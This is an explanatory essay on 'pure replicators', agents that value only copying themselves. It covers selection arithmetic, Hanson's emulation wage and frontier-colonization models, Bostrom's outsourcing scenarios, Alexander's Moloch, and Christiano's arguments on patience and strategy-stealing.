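# Pure Replicators: Could We Endorse Descendants Who Value Only Copying Themselves?

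## What a pure replicator is, and what it means to endorse its future

A pure replicator is an agent whose only final aim is to make more copies of itself and to gather the resources that copying takes. Philosophers, economists and others discuss the idea when they ask what our descendants will be like in the very long run, after many rounds of competition with one another. Descendants here include biological people, artificial minds, and emulations, which are computer minds made by copying the working structure of a particular brain. The worry is that agents who spend effort on anything besides spreading will lose ground to agents who don't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes futures in which evolution goes on producing complex and intelligent things while eliminating every form of being that we care about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned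 to the worry in a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, where he used the word "locusts" for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

Whether such agents will win is a question about evolution and economics, separate from the question of whether a world full of them would have any value. Someone could be confident about the answer to one and have no idea about the other. The two questions share terms, mostly borrowed from biology and moral philosophy.

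### Copies, selection and fitness

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) as a more general term than "gene". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes his later definition, "anything in the universe of which copies are made". By this definition, a page that someone photocopies is a replicator, even though the machine does the copying. So is a gene, which cannot be copied without elaborate molecular machinery around it. Dawkins listed longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity as a replicator's basic properties, meaning that the type has to last, multiply, and come through copying mostly unchanged. On his account, the information is what lasts, since no gene survives for long as a physical object.

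Selection is the process by which types that spread faster come to make up more of a population. Even a small difference in copying rate can turn a rare type into the majority. Suppose one type of agent leaves 11 copies in each generation for every 10 its rival leaves, and begins as one agent in a thousand. Its numbers relative to the rival's grow by a factor of 1.1 per generation, so it is in the majority after 73 generations. That many generations would take animals a long time, but software that can copy itself in minutes might get through them in an afternoon.

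Fitness is the rate at which a type spreads relative to others in a given environment. Philosophers of biology have had trouble making this precise. If "fitter" just means "left more offspring", then it is true by definition that the fittest leave more offspring. The usual solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, is to treat fitness as a propensity, like fragility. An organism can be fit and still die childless through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never break.

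Averages can mislead here too, because growth multiplies. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which organism *a* has two offspring every year while *b* has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but over any two years *a*'s line grows by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4 and *b*'s by only 1 × 3 = 3. After ten generations *a* has 1,024 descendants and *b* has 243. (The entry prints 512 for *a*, which is one doubling short.) Long-run success depends on the compounded rate, so a type that spreads steadily can beat one with the same average that spreads in bursts.

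The words "in a given environment" also matter. Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness forms a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. Being fitter doesn't make a type better. In Bostrom's example, a plague kills every mammal. The pathogen would have proved fitter, but nobody would conclude that the outcome was good.

### Value drift, and wanting things for their own sake

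Value drift is change over generations in what the agents who shape the future ultimately care about. The Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* explains that the phrase sounds alarming because, in models of rational choice, an agent's beliefs change as it learns while its values stay fixed and anchor its decisions. Real values do change, since children see the world differently from their parents and people change over a single lifetime. *The future of values* predicts that if things go on as they have for thousands of years, our distant descendants' values will be as strange to us as ours would be to our distant ancestors.

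Values can drift without selection. In a town that prizes fine carpentry and large families, each generation might care a little less about carpentry because fashions change. But if families who ignore carpentry have more time and money for children, and the children take after their parents, selection drives the drift in a predictable direction. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, calls the worrying version of this value erosion. Its *Value erosion* page quotes Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, on competition that could spread forms of life which "lock-in bad values". The opposite of drift is value lock-in, which the forum's *Value lock-in* page defines as a state in which nobody can any longer alter the values that determine the long-term future.

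An agent values something finally when it wants that thing for its own sake, and instrumentally when it wants it as a means to something else. Most people value a bus ticket instrumentally and the company of their friends finally. Bostrom points out that we usually value corporations and states only instrumentally, as far as they serve human needs, and dissolve them without regret when they benefit no sentient creature.

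Carlsmith applies the distinction to resources. A paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an artificial agent with a pointless goal, wants matter and energy to turn into paperclips. It would hate to burn a galaxy just to reach the next one slightly faster, because a burnt galaxy makes no paperclips. His locusts would burn it happily, since all they want is to consume. A pure replicator is somewhere between the two. It has some reason to conserve resources that a locust lacks, because it can't build copies from what it has wasted. But it would burn one galaxy if that let it reach and fill two more.

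### Genes, indifferent agents and agents that want copies

People use "replicator" for three quite different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Genes have no desires. Dawkins called them selfish because alleles, the alternative versions of a gene that can occupy the same place on a chromosome, can spread only at each other's expense. The creatures that genes build generally don't want what would spread the genes, either. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, and that a woman with the same aim would donate eggs. Few people do. We want sex, love and children to raise. Pursuing these led to descendants under ancestral conditions, but often doesn't now. Bostrom contrasts such desires with "a direct preference for reproductive success", which he thinks humans might eventually evolve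 if technology and society stood still for long enough.

Human reproduction copies genes rather than the person who has the desires, and sexual reproduction shuffles each parent's genes, so no one passes on a whole self. An emulation could make an exact copy of itself, with the same memories and desires. Selection would then act directly on what the agent wants, instead of on genes that influence its wants indirectly. The idea of a pure replicator is therefore much more natural for emulations than for animals.

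Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies conscious experience, used the term differently. In *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), he defined a pure replicator as an intelligence "indifferent towards the valence of its conscious states and those of others", where valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Such an intelligence puts everything it has into surviving and reproducing, even if that means continuous suffering for itself or others, and it gains an advantage by devoting nothing to making the world better. He granted that in a trivial sense natural selection can produce only pure replicators, since whatever exists descends from things that reproduced. He thought this reading unhelpful because it ignores the difference between a virus and an animal that cares a great deal about how it feels. He suggested that an income-maximizing colleague who relies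 on stimulants may already be turning into a pure replicator.

Gómez-Emilsson (2017) repeated the definition in *The Universal Plot* and built an ethics around it. He arranged moral outlooks in a sequence. It starts with a battle between good and evil, moves to a balance between them, then to a view of people as more or less wise, and ends with the outlook he favours, "Consciousness vs. Pure Replicators". In that outlook, the basic conflict is between beings who care how experience feels and patterns that are merely good at getting copied.

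He also formalized the conflict. An agent has to choose some system *s*, perhaps a brain or a computer, to turn inputs *i* into outputs *o* under physical constraints *c*. The function e(o|i, s, c) measures how efficiently the system does this, and v(s|i) measures how good or bad the system feels while doing it. The agent picks the system with the highest expected value of U(e, v), weighting each input by how often it comes up. U rises with v for an altruistic agent but does not depend on v for a pure replicator. Suppose one system does 11 units of work with the energy another needs for 10, but the more efficient system suffers. The pure replicator always chooses the more efficient system, while the altruist sometimes chooses the other. If the saved energy goes into copying, the 73-generation calculation applies and the altruists dwindle.

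The argument is conditional, as Gómez-Emilsson says. It works only if an agent's chances of reproducing do not depend on its altruism, and if the system that uses the fewest resources feels worse than some alternative. It also assumes that valence is a real, measurable quantity, which he admits is highly controversial. Even if competition did eliminate every agent that cares about feeling, it would take more argument to show that the survivors want to replicate, because an agent can be indifferent to feeling without wanting copies of itself. A paperclip maximizer, for example, cares nothing for anyone's experience and has no special interest in copying itself. Gómez-Emilsson's definition includes both traits, but his equation covers only the indifference. He also writes that our genes are "presumably" pure replicators, although his definition covers only intelligences and a gene isn't one.

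The pure replicator of the opening definition actively wants copies of itself. It wants nothing else for its own sake, so it is also indifferent to feeling in Gómez-Emilsson's sense, at least ultimately. It might still look after its workers' moods if cheerful workers made more copies, just as a farmer with no love of animals may keep the barn warm.

### Whose approval counts, and how much of it

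The test of a pure replicator future is whether we could approve of it. The replicators' own approval can't settle the question, since an agent that wants only copies of itself will approve of a universe full of them. Our present opinions are also an unreliable standard, because some of them rest on mistakes. Philosophers therefore ask what someone would value if they were better informed, more consistent and more reflective. This procedure is called idealization, and endorsement that survives it is called reflective endorsement. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, a research group that works on the long-term future, gives a simple example of the effect of better information. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society, and they would agree if they both knew the facts. Other disputes would remain, because the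 people in them want different things.

Idealizing one's values differs from protecting the values one already has. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that people who alter their own minds might first sign safety pacts, which would empower agents they trust, possibly including copies of themselves, to reverse the change if those agents believe it has altered them in a way they would not have approved of beforehand. Such a pact guards against drift, but it would also preserve any error the earlier self held. An idealized judge may drop the error. But reflection changes people's values too, and it isn't obvious how to tell a value that careful thought has improved from one that has worn away.

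Such a judge could endorse a replicator future at three levels. The weakest is to find something in it worth keeping, the next is to judge it better overall than an empty universe, and the strongest is to choose it over the available alternatives.

These judgments can differ. Carlsmith guesses that a locust world might be effectively valueless, or actively bad because it contains a great deal of suffering, or less bleak than either, since agents that build spaceships have to be intelligent and may be conscious. If it held no conscious beings, there would be nothing in it to keep, and the judge might rank it equal to an empty universe. If it were full of misery but had a few real friendships, it would contain something worth keeping but still be worse than nothing. If life there were mildly pleasant on balance, it would be better than an empty universe but could still be a terrible thing to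 choose. Bostrom argues that even if agents who enjoy life for its own sake survived in undiminished numbers, the outcome would be a disaster, because their fitter competitors would have used up resources that could have gone to something better.

The last verdict depends on the alternatives. Stopping competition requires control, and Carlsmith lists totalitarian rule and stagnation among the ways that control could go wrong. The economist Robin Hanson, in *On Evolved Values*, thinks that a civilization that froze its legacy values would risk a slow rot. Someone who expected every alternative to end in one of these ways might pick the replicators without admiring them. If extinction weren't an option, they might even pick the replicators while thinking their world worse than an empty one.

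### Two meanings of "lower bound"

The replicator future could be called the lower bound of value drift in two senses. It could be the end point of drift under selection, where competition has removed every value that did not, on balance, help its holders replicate. Or it could be the worst future that any kind of drift could reach. Whether the end point of selection is also the worst possible future is an open question.

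Evolution may have no end point. Hanson allows that it could have many equilibria, that in some of them maximizing reproduction might happen to serve other values too, and that an equilibrium might drift. Carlsmith notes that competitive advantage can run in loops, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, in which case a population might cycle forever.

How good or bad a future of pure replicators would be could depend on facts about minds that nobody knows yet. Gómez-Emilsson imagines a lucky universe in which good feeling turns out to be the most efficient way to process information. There, the most ruthless replicators would fill space with bliss simply because it was efficient. In the opposite universe, only bad feeling gives an advantage, and he calls the result "Hell". He expects both kinds of feeling to be useful in some contexts. In the lucky universe, selection would end far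 from the worst future, which would have to come about some other way, for instance through agents who want others to suffer. Carlsmith notes that sadists are not necessarily competitive, so selection might never favour them. But values can drift without selection, and a sadistic regime that had locked in its values would not need to be competitive.

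## How competition could strip agents of every other value

A population can lose something it values without anyone deciding to give it up. The most detailed account of how this might happen to our descendants begins with wages. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers could make emulations (he called them uploads) before they could write human-level artificial intelligence from scratch. He compared this to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the whole program works. Three decades later, it looks doubtful that emulations will come first, but the wage argument doesn't depend on that because it applies to any worker that can be copied.

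### Cheap copies and falling wages

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her painting, her spouse or her job, but with all her training. Hanson thinks she might plausibly agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. The copy wouldn't need money to start, since it could borrow the price of its computer and body and repay the loan from its wages. So she keeps agreeing to copies as long as a lawyer's pay stays above the lowest income she thinks makes life worth living.

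Each copy of an emulated lawyer competes with the existing lawyers, so the wage falls. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and running an emulation and paying off its hardware costs $5,000 a year. If one emulated lawyer is willing to live on $8,000 a year, including those costs, she will allow copies of herself until the wage falls to $8,000. If another lawyer of equal skill would accept $6,000, his copies keep multiplying after hers stop, and the wage settles around $6,000. Most contract lawyers are then copies of him. The result would be the same even if nearly all the other lawyers had refused to be copied. Hanson's argument requires only a few lawyers who accept copying, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up.

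Wages could stop falling at either of two limits. One, which Hanson calls a values limit, is the wage at which almost no capable emulation thinks more copies are worth making. The other is a subsistence limit, where any further cut would lower productivity so much that workers couldn't afford even the lower standard of living. In the example, $6,000 is a values limit and $5,000 is roughly the subsistence limit. Few productive people today would work for subsistence wages, so if values stayed as they are, wages would stop falling well above that level.

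Hanson expects values to change instead. As pay falls, only emulations who value life even when it is hard keep multiplying, so their outlook becomes more common. Eventually someone appears who would accept $5,500. Investors would speed this up by seeking out capable people with extreme and pliable values, since they make the best borrowers.

Selection would then shape more than attitudes to pay. An emulation might make a copy for a venture that will probably fail but could pay off enormously. The copy will most likely run out of money, and its creditors will evict it from its hardware. Some emulations would think of that as dying, and others as not much worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk. Hanson expects selection to favor the second attitude. He thinks children would become a poor investment too, because an adult copy can start work at once. On his account, selection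 ultimately favors the best long-term return on a lineage's money. Emulations who copied themselves freely just because they liked having copies would boom for a while and then fall behind. So he expects emulations to drop any "frills" that don't pay for themselves in productivity, though he doesn't expect them to become as poor as possible.

Fast copying makes this different from most of human history. Bostrom points out that average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and that an emulation population might double in days. Even if the population doubled only once a month, and output doubled every year, after twelve months 4,096 times as many emulations would share twice the output. Income per head would have fallen to 1/2,048 of what it was, so someone who began on $100,000 would have about $49. In practice, incomes would hit the $5,000 floor in less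 than five months, and after that the population could grow only as fast as output.

Output might grow much faster than that. In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that the world economy could double every few weeks. If it doubled every two weeks while the population still doubled monthly, income per head would rise. But as long as a new copy earned more than it cost, someone would profit by making another, so there is no obvious reason the population would keep doubling only monthly. Growth in resources also has to slow eventually. Bostrom notes that even a civilization spreading in all directions at the speed of light gains resources only polynomially, while an unchecked population grows exponentially. A sphere that has been expanding at light speed for 1,000 years takes another 260 years to double its volume, and then another 327 to double it again.

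Hanson puts the odds that *The Age of Em* is a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, according to Fitch's interview with him, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. A reviewer for Econlib (2016) was willing to suspend disbelief about emulations but still complained that Hanson's reasoning from them wasn't very rigorous. The wage argument is simple enough to check, and it depends heavily on nobody stopping the copying. Hanson expected that governments might forbid or restrict copying, but he thought that without a world government or strong international agreements, this would only delay the transition until some country went ahead.

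### Minds that outsource themselves and minds that only work

Bostrom begins with the same technology and asks what would be left of the workers. In his scenario of the mindless outsourcers, neuroscientists learn to separate the modules of emulated minds and connect them to other people's. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so competition pushes everyone toward the standard. Emulations then start outsourcing their abilities. One stops doing arithmetic because it can rent time from a company that does arithmetic better. Another hires a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually some hand over their personal decisions to a service that scans their goals and manages their assets accordingly. Each purchase makes sense to the buyer. Emulations who insist on doing things themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and over time they lose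 out to those who outsource.

Nobody can say in advance how far this process would go. Bostrom admits that human-sized minds might turn out to be efficient, for instance if a mind's mathematics, language and decision-making modules had to be tailored to one another. But human minds may be the best design only for brains built from neurons, and emulations could copy modules at will and send signals between parts of different minds. The worst outcome is a rich and technologically brilliant society, in a sense "uninhabited" according to Bostrom, that contains no one whose welfare matters because none of its parts is conscious.

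The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a small laboratory precedent for this kind of stripping down. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA on a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. It only had to get copied, so the shortest and fastest strands took over. This resembles outsourcing in that both the RNA and the outsourcers drop whatever their surroundings supply. The analogy is weaker in that Spiegelman gave his RNA everything it needed, while an emulation in a market has to pay for what it needs, so it would lose only the parts of itself that didn't help it earn.

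In the other scenario, minds stay whole but have no activity or enjoyment beyond what raises their output. Bostrom calls these workers, who may well be conscious, all-work-no-play agents. He imagines "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. He contrasts both these agents and the outsourcers with eudaemonic agents, who stay conscious and still pursue things like friendship, sport and philosophy for pleasure. Bostrom asks what reason we have to be confident that such inclinations, which served our ancestors, will stay adaptive.

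People now thrive while doing things that don't help them reproduce, but Bostrom argues that this mismatch between our desires and reproductive success is an evolutionary disequilibrium that may not last. Two limits keep our numbers down. We don't want as many children as we could support, and human bodies produce them slowly. Thomas Malthus warned that population growth would drag wages back down, and two centuries of rising incomes seem to have refuted him. Bostrom thinks incomes rose because both limits were in place. Emulation removes the biological limit, and selection could remove our reluctance to have more children. He sees a hint of how in the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and whose women have had nine children each on average.

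Bostrom uses the two scenarios to argue against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution's record so far gives us good grounds to expect it to keep improving things. He doesn't claim that either scenario will come true. If they are merely possible and we can't tell how likely they are, that is enough to make the Panglossian confidence misplaced.

### How fast a small advantage takes over

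The speed at which one type displaces another depends only on the difference between their growth rates. Suppose two types grow steadily at rates r1 and r2, compounding continuously. After a time t their numbers are N1·e^(r1·t) and N2·e^(r2·t), where N1 and N2 are the numbers they started with. Dividing one by the other gives

ratio after time t = (N1/N2) · e^((r1 − r2)·t)

Suppose the faster type starts at 1% of the population and grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the rest. To reach 99%, its ratio to the rest must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, and dividing by 0.001 gives roughly 9,200 years. With an advantage of one percentage point it takes about 920 years, and with ten points, about 92.

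It makes little difference how rare the faster type is at first. At the same small advantage, going from one in a million to 1% takes about 9,200 years, about as long as going from 1% to 99%. So ensuring that nearly everyone started out with decent values would do little good. Bostrom thinks we can assume that at least some people alive now would upload, copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it raised their fitness, and by the formula a few such people are enough for their type to take over eventually.

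The same arithmetic applies to wealth. If two investors earn 10% a year, and one reinvests all of it while the other spends a tenth of the return on concerts, their fortunes grow at 10% and 9%. If the concert-goer starts with 99% of their combined wealth, that share falls to 1% in a little over 900 years.

These results assume that the advantage lasts. A 0.1-point advantage would have to hold for nearly as long as people have farmed, and over that time the environment has changed so often that what helped in one era was a handicap in the next. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, thinks we underrate competition partly because technology has lately been changing too fast for selection to run its course at any one level. If technological change slowed or stopped, selection would have time to act.

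Children also don't always keep their parents' values. If women in a group had nine children each while everyone else had two, the group could grow from one person in ten thousand to a majority in seven generations. But if four-fifths of those children left the group when they grew up, only 1.8 per woman would stay, and the group would shrink. Human cultures often lose members this way. Emulations that reproduce by copying would pass on their values much more reliably.

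### Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) gave this kind of process its best-known name, Moloch. He took the name from an Allen Ginsberg poem that uses Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, as an image of civilization. Alexander's Moloch is a metaphor for competition that makes everyone give up something they value because whoever doesn't is displaced. He calls these situations multipolar traps and gives more than a dozen examples, including arms races and companies that can't afford to pay better than their rivals.

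In one thought experiment, some rats arrive on an island full of food, where they live at leisure and make great art. After a few generations there are ten thousand of them, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Its share of the population grows each generation until no rat makes art, though the rats never decided together to give it up. Any sect that tries to bring art back goes extinct, as does a sect that limits itself to two children per couple for the common good.

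Alexander thinks that four things have kept humanity from ending up like the rats. For now, we have more resources than we need to survive. Physical limits make some cruelties unprofitable, since an exhausted slave does bad work. Markets and elections partly reward those who give people what they want, so a coffee grower has to keep his customers and his pickers reasonably satisfied. Governments and customs also let people coordinate. He expects technology to weaken each of these. Fast copying would use up the spare resources, drugs could keep a slave awake, and if a robot picked the coffee, the grower would no longer have to care what the pickers want.

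The writer at Nintil replied that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that things look much better if they are 95% selfish. That is a fair point about some traps. People who care slightly about others will sometimes give something up for them, and that may be enough to get fishermen to stop polluting a lake. The point applies less well to the rats, because the sect that limited its own offspring vanished because it was unselfish. A small amount of generosity survives selection only if generous agents leave as many descendants as selfish ones, or if others make sure that they do.

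### Races that everyone regrets, and contests that someone wins

Alexander's examples mix two processes that can look alike from outside. In a race, all the competitors share a value, but each gives it up for fear of losing to the others, even though they would all prefer that everyone kept it. In a contest, a type of agent that never had the value beats a type that did.

Suppose two teams of emulations are bidding for a contract worth 10. Each can spend its evenings on music, which its members value at 2, or work through them. If both play music, they split the contract and get 5 + 2 = 7 each. If only one works evenings, it wins the whole contract and gets 10, and the other gets only the 2 from its music. If both work, they get 5 each. Whatever one team does, the other does better by working, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 7. Both would agree to keep evenings free if someone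 could enforce the agreement.

If one of the two music-loving teams were replaced by a team that cares nothing for music, the new team would get 5 whether both teams took their evenings off or both worked, so it would gain nothing from an agreement to take evenings off. The music lovers could pay it 1 to sign, which would leave each team with 6. But the music lovers' 6 would be 4 in money and 2 in music, while their rivals' 6 would all be money. If money buys copies, the rivals could make 50% more copies than the music lovers, who would keep their evenings but become a smaller part of the next generation.

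Real cases often combine races and contests. Assadi describes an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, whether because actors' preferences change, different types of actor come to dominate, or actors harm one another. His historical example is the spread of farming, which got more food from the same land. Farmers could therefore outnumber foragers and win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Some foragers joined the race by taking up farming to keep their land, while others refused, lost the contest and were driven off.

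People in a race still want what they gave up and would go back to it if competition eased, whereas a contest leaves nobody who wants it. But a race that goes on long enough can turn into a contest. Bostrom remarks that some eudaemonic agents might stay competitive by keeping their inclinations "perpetually suppressed", or by losing them. An agent that suppresses a wish to play might still act on it at a bad moment, which an agent without the wish would not do. If that gives agents without the wish even a tiny advantage, then under the formula they eventually replace the others.

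### The race to the stars

On Earth, a government might still enforce a treaty between the music teams. Hanson (1998) thinks enforcement would fail at the edge of an expanding wave of interstellar colonists, the setting of *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. The "commons" are the stars and other resources that nobody owns yet. In his model, small colonizing craft called seeds land at oases such as star systems. A colony grows at each oasis and spends its resources on launching more seeds. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in their values, that colonies can act on those values independently, and that selection has had enough time to determine who is at the front.

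The calculation turns on two quantities. One is how many surviving offspring each colony has:

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources a colony has gathered when it launches, C is the cost of one more seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to arrive. The other is the speed of the lineage, which is the distance of each hop divided by the time from one landing to the next. The strategy that holds the front is the fastest one for which G is at least 1.

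Suppose every seed costs one unit, one in a hundred survives, and each hop of 10 light-years takes 20 years at half the speed of light. One lineage waits 100 years at each star, gathers 1,000 units and launches 1,000 seeds, of which ten arrive. It advances 10 light-years every 120 years. Another waits only 50 years, gathers 100 units and launches 100 seeds, of which one arrives. It advances 10 light-years every 70 years. After 10,000 years, the first lineage is about 830 light-years out and the second is past 1,400.

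If more than one of a colony's seeds survived on average, its descendants could hurry more and still replace themselves, and any that did would pull ahead. So Hanson concludes that at a stable front, exactly one of the seeds a colony launches survives, on average, to found another. The colony spends the rest of its wealth on seeds that die on the way. Hanson adds that colonists would give up enormous wealth for tougher seeds. If one in a trillion ordinary seeds arrives, one in a million would arrive if seeds were twice as tough, and one in a thousand if they were four times as tough.

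A colonist who stopped to build something beautiful would fall behind. Hanson compares the colonization front to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who drop back multiply and fill in the region behind the front, but they keep the values that their ancestors' journey selected for, so they rush to catch up instead of building a lasting civilization. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a version for general readers, Hanson (2008) describes lives with few luxuries, as hard as those of wild animals or of most humans who have ever lived. He adds that the colonists could still find value and happiness in them.

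This selects for speed more than for numbers. In the example above, the lineage with one surviving offspring per generation outcompetes the lineage with ten at the front. An agent that wanted as many copies as possible in the next generation would be badly suited to living there.

Whether competition strips colonists of their other values depends largely on whether anyone can police the frontier. In a March 1998 mailing-list message, Hanson argued that once some colonists get ahead of the rest, the cost of catching them grows roughly exponentially with their lead. In a 2008 chapter, he added that a home world that is still growing and innovating quickly could send richer and better-armed ships to overrun them. This becomes harder as growth slows. If a central authority kept colonists to one set of values until the slowdown, and the colonists kept enforcing those values on one another, the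 competitive race to colonize need never start.

*Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, observes that the hops in Hanson's model are short, which gives selection many generations to act on. Crossing 100,000 light-years in hops of 10 takes 10,000 generations, whereas a seed that could make the whole trip in one flight would arrive with the values its makers gave it. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly travel a million light-years in a single voyage, but whether one could is an open engineering question. He claims only that his analysis has at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants. His 1998 paper also leaves out slower waves of colonists with quite different values, which might follow the first wave and use whatever it had left.

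Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), a blog, asked how large the frontier's advantage would be. It imagined two neighbouring civilizations setting out at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. The Locusts might expand slightly faster, but the Eudaimonians might lose very little of the universe if they could copy the Locusts' methods for as long as the expansion lasted and enjoy themselves afterwards. This idea is known as the strategy-stealing assumption.

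### Dying out and being dwarfed

Bostrom distinguishes two ways eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. They might gradually lose their resources to outsourcers and drudges until they went extinct, as species usually do when a rival displaces them. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept falling.

The share formula contains only the difference between growth rates, so it gives the same result whether the eudaemonic agents are declining in number or only being outgrown. With the same 0.1-point advantage, if the eudaemonic agents' numbers hold steady while their rivals grow by 0.1% a year, they go from 99% of the population to 1% in about 9,200 years. If their numbers fall by 0.05% a year while their rivals' rise by 0.05%, the shares change in exactly the same way, but only about one in a hundred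 of the eudaemonic agents is left at the end.

Whether eudaemonic agents survive depends largely on property. Once everything in a finite region is taken, one side can expand only by taking from the other. Eudaemonic agents would survive if they could keep what they owned, but Bostrom doubts that they could in the long run. More productive rivals might rob them outright, or influence governments to pass laws that gradually took their property. He doesn't think extinction is certain, however. Unlike plants and animals competing for a niche, agents can negotiate, and some eudaemonic agents might strike a good bargain with whichever coalition was going to win.

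Secure property would still protect only what they owned at the start. If they held a thousand stars in a galaxy of 100 billion and their rivals took the rest, they would own one star in a hundred million. Hanson's 1994 article describes a similar outcome on a smaller scale. He tells readers who don't want to be copied to get used to their descendants having a shrinking share of the world's wealth and population, "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". Such people could own shares in firms that lend to emulations, and grow richer every year while the emulations' wages fell. Hanson offers this as reassurance, because the family would be better off than it is today. Bostrom calls such an outcome a disaster because he also considers the stars that went to the rivals.

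## Whether selection favours agents that care only about copies

An emulation who never takes an evening off might be saving up to fill a galaxy with happy people, or she might only want to pay for more emulations like herself. Competition eliminates her leisure in both cases. It isn't obvious how competition could also eliminate every other reason she has for working, as it would have to do to make her a pure replicator. Competition depends on what she does, and she can do exactly what a replicator would do while ultimately wanting something else.

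### Patience

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2013 blog post that selection doesn't favour selfishness at all. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, quotes the post's central claim, "What natural selection selects for is patience." Anyone who cares about the far future has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off rivals, whatever they want the future to contain. Someone who wants a universe of happy people would be foolish to spend everything on making people happy today while a rival who wants a universe of copies expands unchecked. She would do better to match his expansion, or join with others to stop him, and make people happy later.

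Suppose three emulations have equal ability. Ada wants as many copies of herself as possible in ten thousand years, Ben wants as many happy people as possible by then, and Cleo wants a pleasant life now. Cleo spends part of what she earns, so her share of the world's wealth shrinks. Ada and Ben reinvest everything and their wealth grows at the same rate, so selection favours neither over the other. Similarly, in politics, people who care what government will look like in a hundred years can use their influence to shape it while others use theirs on this year's votes.

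On this account, selection removes concern for the near term but leaves the mix of people's aims for the far future roughly unchanged. Christiano thought those aims were mostly altruistic, so he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

Evolution doesn't seem to have favoured agents that care only about copies so far, and Christiano gave two reasons. First, animals don't work backwards from a distant goal to the steps it requires. A rabbit that could see how eating now would serve its plans for the next century wouldn't need to be hungry, but rabbits can't reason this way, so only those with a direct urge to eat survive. Second, parents can't pass on their values intact. Organizations have the same problem, because a long-lived foundation has to hire new staff, who gradually pull it back towards whatever people in general care about. Minds that could plan far ahead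 and build successors with exactly their own aims would avoid both problems.

A commenter on the post pointed out that this assumes a lot. People would have to build such planners before much more evolution took place, and give them the altruistic values we have now. The planners would then have to compete with rivals who planned less carefully and let their values drift. A mind that kept its values fixed might be too inefficient to do that, even if it could last indefinitely in a world it controlled alone. Christiano replied that his argument was about the very long run and didn't address the shift to machine intelligence, during which our values could change in important ways. He thought we would probably handle that shift, by which he meant a chance of more than 50% but not 90%.

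Altruists aren't the only patient people, either. Crawford points out that religious and political fanatics also care strongly about the future, and models the contest with the replicator equation, a standard tool for tracking how the shares of different types change:

dx_i/dt = x_i · (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is a group's share of the population, f_i is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share rises as long as the group spreads faster than average. If altruists who care about the far future start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1, the altruists make up 60% of the population after ten steps. Crawford then adds a group of fanatics who start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists climb to about 20% in the first eight steps and then decline, because the growing share of fanatics pushes the average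 rate above the altruists' constant 1.5. After twenty steps the altruists are back to about 1%, and nearly everyone else is a fanatic.

Crawford thinks it implausible that any one group would keep its lead for that long, and doesn't predict that fanatics will win. Fanatics do well when people are frightened, because they offer a simple story and a close-knit group. Altruists may reason better and find allies more easily. But altruists who take the far future seriously have more reason to hesitate, because they know a drastic step could go wrong and they might reject their present values after more thought. A ruler who doesn't care about the next century has no such hesitation about reshaping institutions that will outlast him. Because there are considerations on both sides, Crawford concludes that nobody can assign sensible probabilities to which group will spread faster in the long run.

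Suppose Ada values only copies of herself, while Ben also values other things. If they multiply equally fast, the ratio of Bens to Adas stays constant, and selection doesn't lead to a population of pure replicators. But if valuing only copies gives Ada even a small growth advantage, her copies will eventually make up nearly the whole population.

### Copying a rival's methods

Christiano (2019) returned to the question of whether someone like Ben can always keep up. *The strategy-stealing assumption* proposed as a default that whatever strategy an agent with alien aims uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an equally good one. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, where an extra piece never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could put a piece anywhere and then use that strategy herself,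 so the second player can't have one.

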